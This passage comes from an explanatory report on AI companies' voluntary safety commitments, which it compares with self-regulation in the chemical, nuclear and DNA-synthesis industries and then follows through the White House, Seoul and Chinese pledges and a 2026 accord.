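Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect without a separate clause. Meta acts if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model enables the same catastrophe, Meta can argue that its own is no longer unique. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this argument.

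| Framework | What a competitor does | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scales so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and pressing for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards after public notice, keeping them stronger than the rival's |
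| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fails to adopt similar protections | Reconsider adopting its own |
| Meta, 2025 | Releases a model that enables the same harm | Argue that its own model is not unique |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lacks strong safeguards, or leaves the matter unclear | Proceed, with an explanation in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the best designed of these. It depends on a rival having released a model, which anyone can see, rather than on a guess that a rival is "about to pass" a threshold. It also requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's standard, which limits how far OpenAI can lower its own. But if several careful companies have such clauses, the least careful company's standard still determines how low each of them may go.

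### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Unlike the pause commitment, this pledge didn't depend on a dangerous capability or on what a competitor did, so OpenAI could start providing the computing power immediately.

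The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. OpenAI promised 20% of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If its total computing power tripled, the same amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI never explained publicly how it would measure the share, and nobody outside the company could check it.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year project. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised 20%.

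Computing power was scarce, and when the people building products also wanted it, OpenAI broke its promise to the team. It didn't argue that circumstances had made the pledge unwise, or amend it as Anthropic did with its policy. The public found out only because people who knew about the shortfall talked. In effect, only employees could judge whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, and they had to leave or leak to be heard.

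### What it cost to change a promise

OpenAI lost Sutskever and Leike, two of its best-known researchers, and Leike joined Anthropic. It is unclear how much the compute pledge had to do with their departures, because Leike also objected to OpenAI's priorities more generally, and Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier. OpenAI faced no legal penalty, and there was no sign that customers left.

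The main harm to Anthropic was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz reports that nearly all mainstream coverage described the company as walking back its core safety promises, and concludes that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He compares the rewrite to an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which Anthropic says it never promised. People who had been disappointed both times were likely to put less trust in its later promises.

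That didn't keep Anthropic from seeking investors, and eight months later it filed to sell shares. This is not surprising, because an audience cost restrains a company only if the audience has something the company needs. Safety researchers cared most about the pause commitment, while customers and shareholders would have borne much of the cost if Anthropic had kept it.

California law didn't make it harder for Anthropic to rewrite its policy. It lets a developer change its published framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, and Anthropic's legal duties were in a separate document. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards later that year, although an accident had given it a reason to.

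### Promises kept, and promises changed in time

Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment before it was tested, and narrowed its security standard days before that standard would have been tested. Google and OpenAI also revised their policies, ending Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons and OpenAI's ban on military use. Companies have an obvious reason to drop a promise before it is tested, since dropping it during the test looks like choosing profit over safety rather than changing a policy. Karnofsky gives a more honorable reason for the same timing, that a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to other companies. The timing alone can't show which motive mattered more.

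Anthropic did keep one demanding promise. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 although it could not tell from its tests whether its newest model was dangerous. A developer can easily ignore a promise when it is unclear whether its conditions have been met. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this protection without something very like the RSP. Many teams with other priorities had to build filters into the products, keep the filters cheap and fast, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and agree on exemptions. The public goal gave those pushing for the safeguards a way to win arguments over this work. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his testimony about the policy's influence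 more believable.

Anthropic's sacrifice was limited. The company describes the cost as reasonable, and it could keep selling its models with the safeguards in place. A long pause would be a much harder test. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost to itself. A six-week delay to one training run probably doesn't qualify, but the pause in general releases might, because it has no end date.

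## Industry codes in chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did. An industry code is a set of standards that rival companies adopt together, so no single company can loosen it alone. The rivals also have a selfish reason to enforce it, because the public often blames a whole industry for one company's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute whose founding chairman said that each operator "is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

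### How a shared reputation works

Barnett and King measured this effect in the American chemical industry. They tracked companies' share prices for five days after accidents at *other* companies and subtracted the movements they would have expected anyway. Before December 1984, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For several years afterwards, the average drop was about 1.1%.

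A shared reputation gives companies a reason to want a code, but also a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose ten equal companies can each make a safety improvement that costs 10 and saves the industry 30 in expected damage to its reputation, or 3 per company. If all ten make it, each gains 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. But a company that skips the improvement while the other nine make it gains 27 and pays nothing, so it does better by 7. If every company tries to free-ride in this way, none of them makes the improvement.

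The result changes if companies face a penalty of more than 7 for skipping the improvement, because improving is then worthwhile for all of them. It also changes if one company accounts for 40% of the industry and so bears 40% of the damage. That company saves 12 by improving and will do it even if nobody else does. This is why large, well-known companies often lead such efforts.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two further problems. Companies with poor records may join a code to hide among better ones (what economists call adverse selection). Members may also take credit for joining a code without doing the work it requires (a form of moral hazard). Companies can do both more easily when outsiders can't see what each one is doing.

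### Chemicals after Bhopal

Canadian chemical companies launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and required every member to follow it. The industry needed a better reputation, since the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. Companies had to keep reducing waste and pollution, for example, but chose the amounts themselves. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year,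 and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution at 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. American plants above a certain size must report their emissions of many toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

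Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. They also polluted more to begin with, as one would expect if some companies joined for protection. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the code had not caused. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

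#### Why the studies are hard to read

Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. This problem, called self-selection, can distort the results in either direction. If companies that find pollution hard to cut join to learn from others, the code will look less effective than it is. If companies that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the publicity, it will look more effective than it is.

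One remedy is to follow the same company before and after it joins. When King and Lenox did this, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried another remedy, which relies on a company joining with all its plants at once. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the code should show the effect of membership itself. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up its sister plants, although they ran statistical checks for this.

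In an early version of the study, membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. The final version covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Average pollution was then falling by about 4% a year, so membership would have offset about four years of that decline. The reason for the increase is uncertain. King and Lenox suggest that companies may make less effort after joining because they face less outside pressure.

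The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In a study of 2,963 plants over the same years, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which compares members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave an effect less than a quarter as large. The higher estimate assumes that pressure over pollution affects a company's accidents only by influencing whether it joins. This is debatable, because a plant that responds to such pressure by storing less of a toxic chemical also has less to spill.

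Still, both methods point to fewer accidents, and the code could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion makes the news, damages the company's own property and hurts its rivals' share prices within days. A slow increase in emissions does none of these, so other members have little reason to complain about it.

#### What outside certification added

The American association announced changes after King and Lenox published their findings, and from 2005 every member needed outside certification that it was following the code. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal government report as saying that their research helped the programme achieve its promise.

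Two later studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, which it could have without reducing its emissions.

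The association still reports progress without comparing members with other companies. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) lists a 45% fall in members' emissions of sulphur oxides since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, along with outside audits at nearly 1,200 plants. As in the 1990s, these figures don't show what the plants would have emitted without the code.

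Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after 1989, the average accident at one chemical company had almost no effect on other chemical companies' share prices. They found no evidence that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal. The effect shrank because accidents at member companies no longer alarmed investors about the rest of the industry. But non-members' shares benefited as much as members', so a company could get the code's main reward without joining.

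Investors may have been right to worry less if members were having fewer accidents. But the industry became more trusted on pollution without any evidence that the code had reduced its members' pollution. King and Lenox warn of this. Companies that share a reputation can protect it by changing what people think, whereas fishermen who share a fishery have to protect the fish.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

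The nuclear operators' code had much stronger backing. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official American report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, relies partly on Rees to explain how the institute works.

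About twenty people inspect each plant every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other operators for that inspection only. They study the plant's data for two weeks, then spend two weeks on site watching how people work, including how operators handle emergencies in a simulator. They avoid checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes. The institute matches industry salaries, so its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

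Each plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year the institute's president meets privately with the chief executives of all the operators (26 in 2011) and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain on the spot what went wrong. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards the institute congratulates the plants that got a 1. A former executive compared this to winning an Academy Award.

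The public never sees the grades, but the operators' mutual insurer can see them and charges less for plants that score well. An operator that left the institute would probably also lose its insurance. If the institute finds a serious problem that a plant isn't fixing, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close the plant.

#### Which part did the work

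Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that nuclear executives credited peer pressure, and thought private criticism and the involvement of chief executives mattered more than federal authority or penalties. The head of one power company said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about his coal plants. This is good evidence that the meetings held executives' attention, though executives also have an interest in saying they don't need a regulator.

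Other observers point to the regulatory and financial pressure behind the meetings. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet", which rarely intervened but which everyone knew was there. Devanney, a blogger critical of the institute, emphasises money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any of their plants, so each has a direct financial interest in how the others behave, regardless of public opinion.

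*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns against government misconduct, quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official complaining in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the regulator was that weak, the industry's own efforts must account for more of any improvement in safety.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, helps separate these explanations. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. They inspected again, met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent increasingly blunt letters, but for more than two years this was not enough to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel of other operators condemned it, and several top executives lost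 their jobs.

Peer pressure alone failed at the worst plant, and the regulator, the NRC, had to step in. But the NRC acted on concerns the institute had raised, and the operators' panel then pushed for changes in management that went beyond the shutdown. Operators took the institute's criticism more seriously after seeing what it could lead to. At most plants, private criticism was probably enough, partly because executives knew the consequences of ignoring it.

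Economists can't measure the institute's effect as precisely as they have measured Responsible Care's, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare with. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

The institute's advice also tended to save its members money. One of its executives says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Operators were less willing to pay for safety that didn't improve performance. *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, in Physics Today, reported that after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, American operators expected to spend an average of $40 million per reactor on upgrades, compared with about $210 million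 in France and $640 million in Japan, where regulators demanded more. The figures aren't a direct measure of caution, because reactors in the three countries faced different hazards, but they suggest that the American code was better at getting operators to run their plants well than at getting them to buy expensive equipment.

#### Newcomers who don't feel like hostages

The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that several start-ups developing new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join the institute. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed, hoped to join that year. A former NRC official explained that newcomers haven't seen the institute make plants more reliable and tend to regard it as more red tape. They can also fairly complain that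 the institute developed its methods for large conventional reactors. Devanney adds that the big utilities control the institute and don't want to help new competitors.

The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair cites the industry's strong safety culture as the reason. But that culture developed under a regulator that operators feared, and the companies most likely to need inspecting are those outside the institute.

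*Changing Business as Usual* describes two cases in which a voluntary scheme took the place of regulation. In 2004 the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, and four years later the regulator ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Federal officials also refrained from regulating the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, and the electricity companies followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

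### DNA synthesis and the cheaper standard

Some companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. A careful company screens each order by checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Software can do the first check cheaply, but it also flags many harmless orders. An expert then has to review them, which takes time and raises the price.

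In 2009 a group of mostly German companies was finishing a code that required expert review. Two larger competitors, DNA2.0 in the United States and Geneart in Germany, proposed a cheaper standard. Software would compare DNA orders with a fixed list, leaving much less for experts to do. According to Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley scholar who had worked with the German group, critics publicly attacked the proposal as a step backwards, and its sponsors dropped it within months. That November the two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose shared protocol included expert review.

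This is one of the clearest cases of competitors adopting a stricter standard under criticism. No law required it, and Maurer argues that the guidance the US government was then preparing was weaker than the standard the companies had agreed to. He was on one side of the dispute, so his account may favor the winners, but nobody disputes that the companies adopted expert review.

Commercial incentives reinforced the moral argument. Large drug companies buy a lot of DNA and don't want a supplier that might feature in a bioterrorism investigation. The extra cost was also modest, and once the leading companies had all accepted it, none of them could undercut the others by dropping it.

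Extending the standard to every provider and making sure it works have proved harder. The consortium says that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, which leaves out many smaller providers. As DNA has become cheaper, screening has become a larger share of the price, so a company gains more by skipping it. In a test that the FBI approved in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 providers, and 36 of them sent the material. Some of those providers did screen their orders, so agreeing on a protocol had not ensured that it would catch someone trying to evade it. Hardly anyone had checked this before.

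Governments have been slow to require screening by law. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders, which would have put pressure on suppliers through their customers. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required American companies to screen orders, though senators from both parties then proposed one. The European Commission had proposed binding rules in December 2025. More than sixteen years after the companies agreed on a protocol, a company that screened carefully could still lose business to one that did not.

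### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, and repeated this in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

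DuPont took thirteen years to act on this pledge. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked too expensive to sell. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production before the end of the century.

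Three American senators then asked DuPont to keep its promise. On 4 March 1988 its chairman refused, saying that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Eleven days later a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the populated northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

DuPont's decision can be read as an act of conscience because it went further than the treaty required and came within days of the company receiving the kind of evidence it had said would change its mind. DuPont's own scientists took the panel's findings seriously, and the company's old pledge made those findings awkward to dismiss.

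But DuPont was no longer risking much by the time it acted. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The treaty would shrink the market for everyone, so rivals couldn't take over DuPont's sales, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes at higher prices. The evidence probably explains why it acted that month, while the treaty and the substitutes explain why it could afford to. In the late 1970s, when stopping would have been expensive, DuPont judged that the evidence was not yet good enough. DuPont was the judge of whether its own promise applied, as Anthropic was under its promise to pause.

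### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Codes changed conduct when companies would suffer from each other's failures, someone outside each company could see how well it was performing, and persistent failure led to a penalty the company couldn't avoid. It also helped if every serious competitor joined and if companies lost little business by behaving well.

| Condition | Where it held | AI developers in late 2026 |
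|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the rest | Chemicals after Bhopal; nuclear power | Partly. OpenAI's incidents led to calls for laws that would bind every developer |
| Outsiders can see how each company is doing | Nuclear power | Partly. Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators, on terms that the companies largely set |
| Persistent failure brings a serious penalty | Nuclear power | Hardly. State fines are small, and no insurer or regulator can stop a training run |
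| No serious competitor stays outside | Nuclear power until recently; CFCs after the treaty | No. Meta declined to coordinate, and American rules don't bind Chinese developers |
| Good conduct costs little business | Nuclear power, for most improvements; CFCs by 1988 | For publishing policies, yes. For long delays, no |

AI developers resemble nuclear operators more than chemical companies in one respect, because only a few of them are at the frontier. In the example of the ten companies, a developer that bears a large share of the industry's reputation has a reason to improve safety even if others free-ride. Frontier developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for the Forum from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary programmes can use the companies' expertise.

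Competition is the largest difference between the nuclear and AI industries. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so an executive could tell the others about a failing plant without losing customers to them. AI developers compete directly for customers, staff and computing power, so at an AI version of the annual meeting they would have to share safety grades without revealing how the best systems work. *Changing Business as Usual* raised a similar worry about oil companies, whose drilling technology varies more than reactor designs do.

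The penalty would also have to come from outside the industry. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a code. The nuclear institute avoided much of this problem because it inspected and graded plants, while the insurer set the premiums and the NRC ordered the shutdowns. If the institute found a serious danger being ignored, it could call a regulator with the power to close the plant. Embedded evaluators could inspect AI developers, but an evaluator that finds a developer ignoring a serious danger can at most publish what its contract allows.

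Customers might supply some of the missing pressure on AI developers, as drug companies did for DNA synthesis. So far their influence is mixed. A bank may prefer a model that is hard to hijack, but other customers want fewer restrictions, as Anthropic found with biologists. Customers press for safety features that protect them, but they have much less reason to press developers to slow down.

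## Pledges to governments and how well they were kept

AI developers face no regulator as powerful as the one nuclear operators feared, but since 2023 they have made several joint promises to governments. Those governments can ask whether the developers kept their promises, and can legislate if they are not satisfied with the answer.

### What a government adds to a promise

A company can't amend a pledge it signed with rivals as easily as its own policy, though it can still interpret the pledge loosely. Each signatory also sees the others sign, which gives it more reason to expect them to hold back.

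The threat of a law gives a developer another reason to hold. The developer in the earlier example had an m of 5 and a penalty of 6 for amending its promise. That made a total of 11, but it needed 14 to hold when its rival held. Suppose that amending the promise also makes a strict law 20 percentage points more likely, and that the law would mean a loss of 20 for the developer. That adds 4, for a total of 15, so the developer holds. If everyone knows that the government doesn't want a law, the 4 disappears and the developer races.

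But a pledge, like a voluntary framework, can also make a law less likely, so a company may sign to avoid regulation, whether or not it expects to keep the promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden appeared with the leaders of seven AI companies and thanked them for coming back "again and again", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments:

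- test models for dangerous capabilities, using both staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what models can and can't do;
- research the risks to society;
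- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company that only matched its best competitor had no obligations under it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

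Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They used the pledge's wording to split its eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company 1 or 0 on each. A company scored 1 only if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

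The average score was 53%, or 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results for individual promises are more informative than the averages.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
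| Report what models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Wang and colleagues also note this market incentive. Joining a forum was also easy, and all 16 companies got that point for belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government body direct access to their models for testing.

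Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. On the promise about AI-generated sound and images, half the companies got full marks even though it didn't apply to them, because they didn't make models that produce such content. Those scores account for almost 7 percentage points of the overall average.

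#### Early and late signatories

The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

Inflection's score supports this reading. It signed with the first group but scored only 37%, well below the second group's average. The other six early signatories averaged 74%, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The early signatories and the Forum's members are therefore almost the same companies, and they are large, rich and closely watched. The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it published technical guidance on commitments of this kind. But the scores can't separate the effect of the Forum's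 help from that of its members' size, and Inflection is only one company, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

#### What the scores can't show

A company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would have scored zero. It might have had good reason, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Apart from promising to report on their models, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of what they were doing. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators for weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more safely.

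The method can also give a company too high a score. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a breach uncovered only by journalists couldn't lower a score. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

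The study also has no comparison group. King and Lenox could compare chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care, but almost every important American AI developer signed the White House pledge. It has no scores from before July 2023 either. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangers before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing, so it would have earned some of its 83% without any pledge.

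Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define success exactly, fit each type of company, and give the public a way to check compliance, such as a progress report after six months. The 2023 commitments did none of this. President Biden followed them with an executive order that made some reporting compulsory, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The commitments remained in place, but companies no longer had much reason to fear consequences for ignoring them.

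### Seoul and the deadline in Paris

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, which was much easier to check than the White House commitments. Four more companies signed later. The Seoul text also went further than the White House one by committing companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

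Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Naver, a South Korean company, and Magic, an American start-up, published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Cohere and G42 waited until the last days before the deadline.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It applied to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI promised a final version within three months. That took six. Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu published nothing in time. None of the late companies faced a penalty, and governments did not publicly press them.

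The deadline had less influence on what companies wrote. The Seoul signatories' most demanding promise was to stop in the extreme case, but Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks weak on this point. Companies published their frameworks, which outsiders could easily verify, but weakened the promise that might one day force them to give up a product.

#### Google's late report

The Seoul text also called for companies to be open about how they were carrying it out. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report. A short model card, a document summarising a model's abilities and tests, followed about three weeks later, but critics said it lacked detail. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge.

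Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had called the first release "experimental", and the dispute was largely about whether an experimental version that anyone could use counted as a release. OpenAI made a similar argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies were using a gap in the promise, which let each developer decide which of its own models were covered. The White House text had the same gap.

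No sanction followed. But when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities at the same time. The criticism may have helped, but by then Google had signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires a safety report for each new model, so the law is at least as good an explanation.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

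Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier risks. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised the pledge. It is nominally an industry body, but government ministries guide it, so the companies were in effect making their promises in front of the state.

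Much of this resembles what Western developers had promised, and Zhipu signed both the Seoul text and the Chinese one. The Chinese text did not commit companies to publishing thresholds for catastrophic risk or to stopping if they crossed one. Chinese law already required companies to assess the security of chatbots and register them before offering them to the public, although those rules deal mainly with what the chatbots may say.

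Leading Chinese developers have publicly accepted that testing and risk management are part of their job, and an American company can hold them to that. This bears on the argument that restraint by American companies would only help less scrupulous Chinese ones. It is harder to establish whether the Chinese developers do the work. None of the twelve frameworks METR compared in late 2025 came from a Chinese company, so outsiders have had to rely mainly on general scorecards.

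### Grading companies instead of promises

The best known of these is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight developers under 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance, and plans for controlling very advanced AI. It used public documents and an optional questionnaire for the companies. A panel of eight outside experts then graded each company in each area.

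Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. Every company's grade for controlling very advanced AI was its lowest or close to it.

The index and the White House study measure different things. Meta scored 67% for keeping its promises to the White House, the same as Amazon, but got only a D from the index's experts. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done roughly what it promised, while the experts asked whether what it did was good enough. A company can therefore score respectably for compliance by promising little.

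Expert grades are more open to dispute. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, although it left the grading to the panel. Companies that answer the questionnaire can also supply evidence that other companies don't. The Chinese grades need particular care because developers under a strict domestic regulator have less reason to publish the voluntary policies that earn higher grades in the index.

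### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's appeal, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Zuckerberg was the main architect of the AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he discussed it there with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, then circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

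Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected Amodei's proposal more clearly than any other executives earlier that month, and the Accord's text reflects their view. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Accord contains no commitment to slow down, but Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

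It sets out four layers of control. In December the signatories met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for all four, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
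| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
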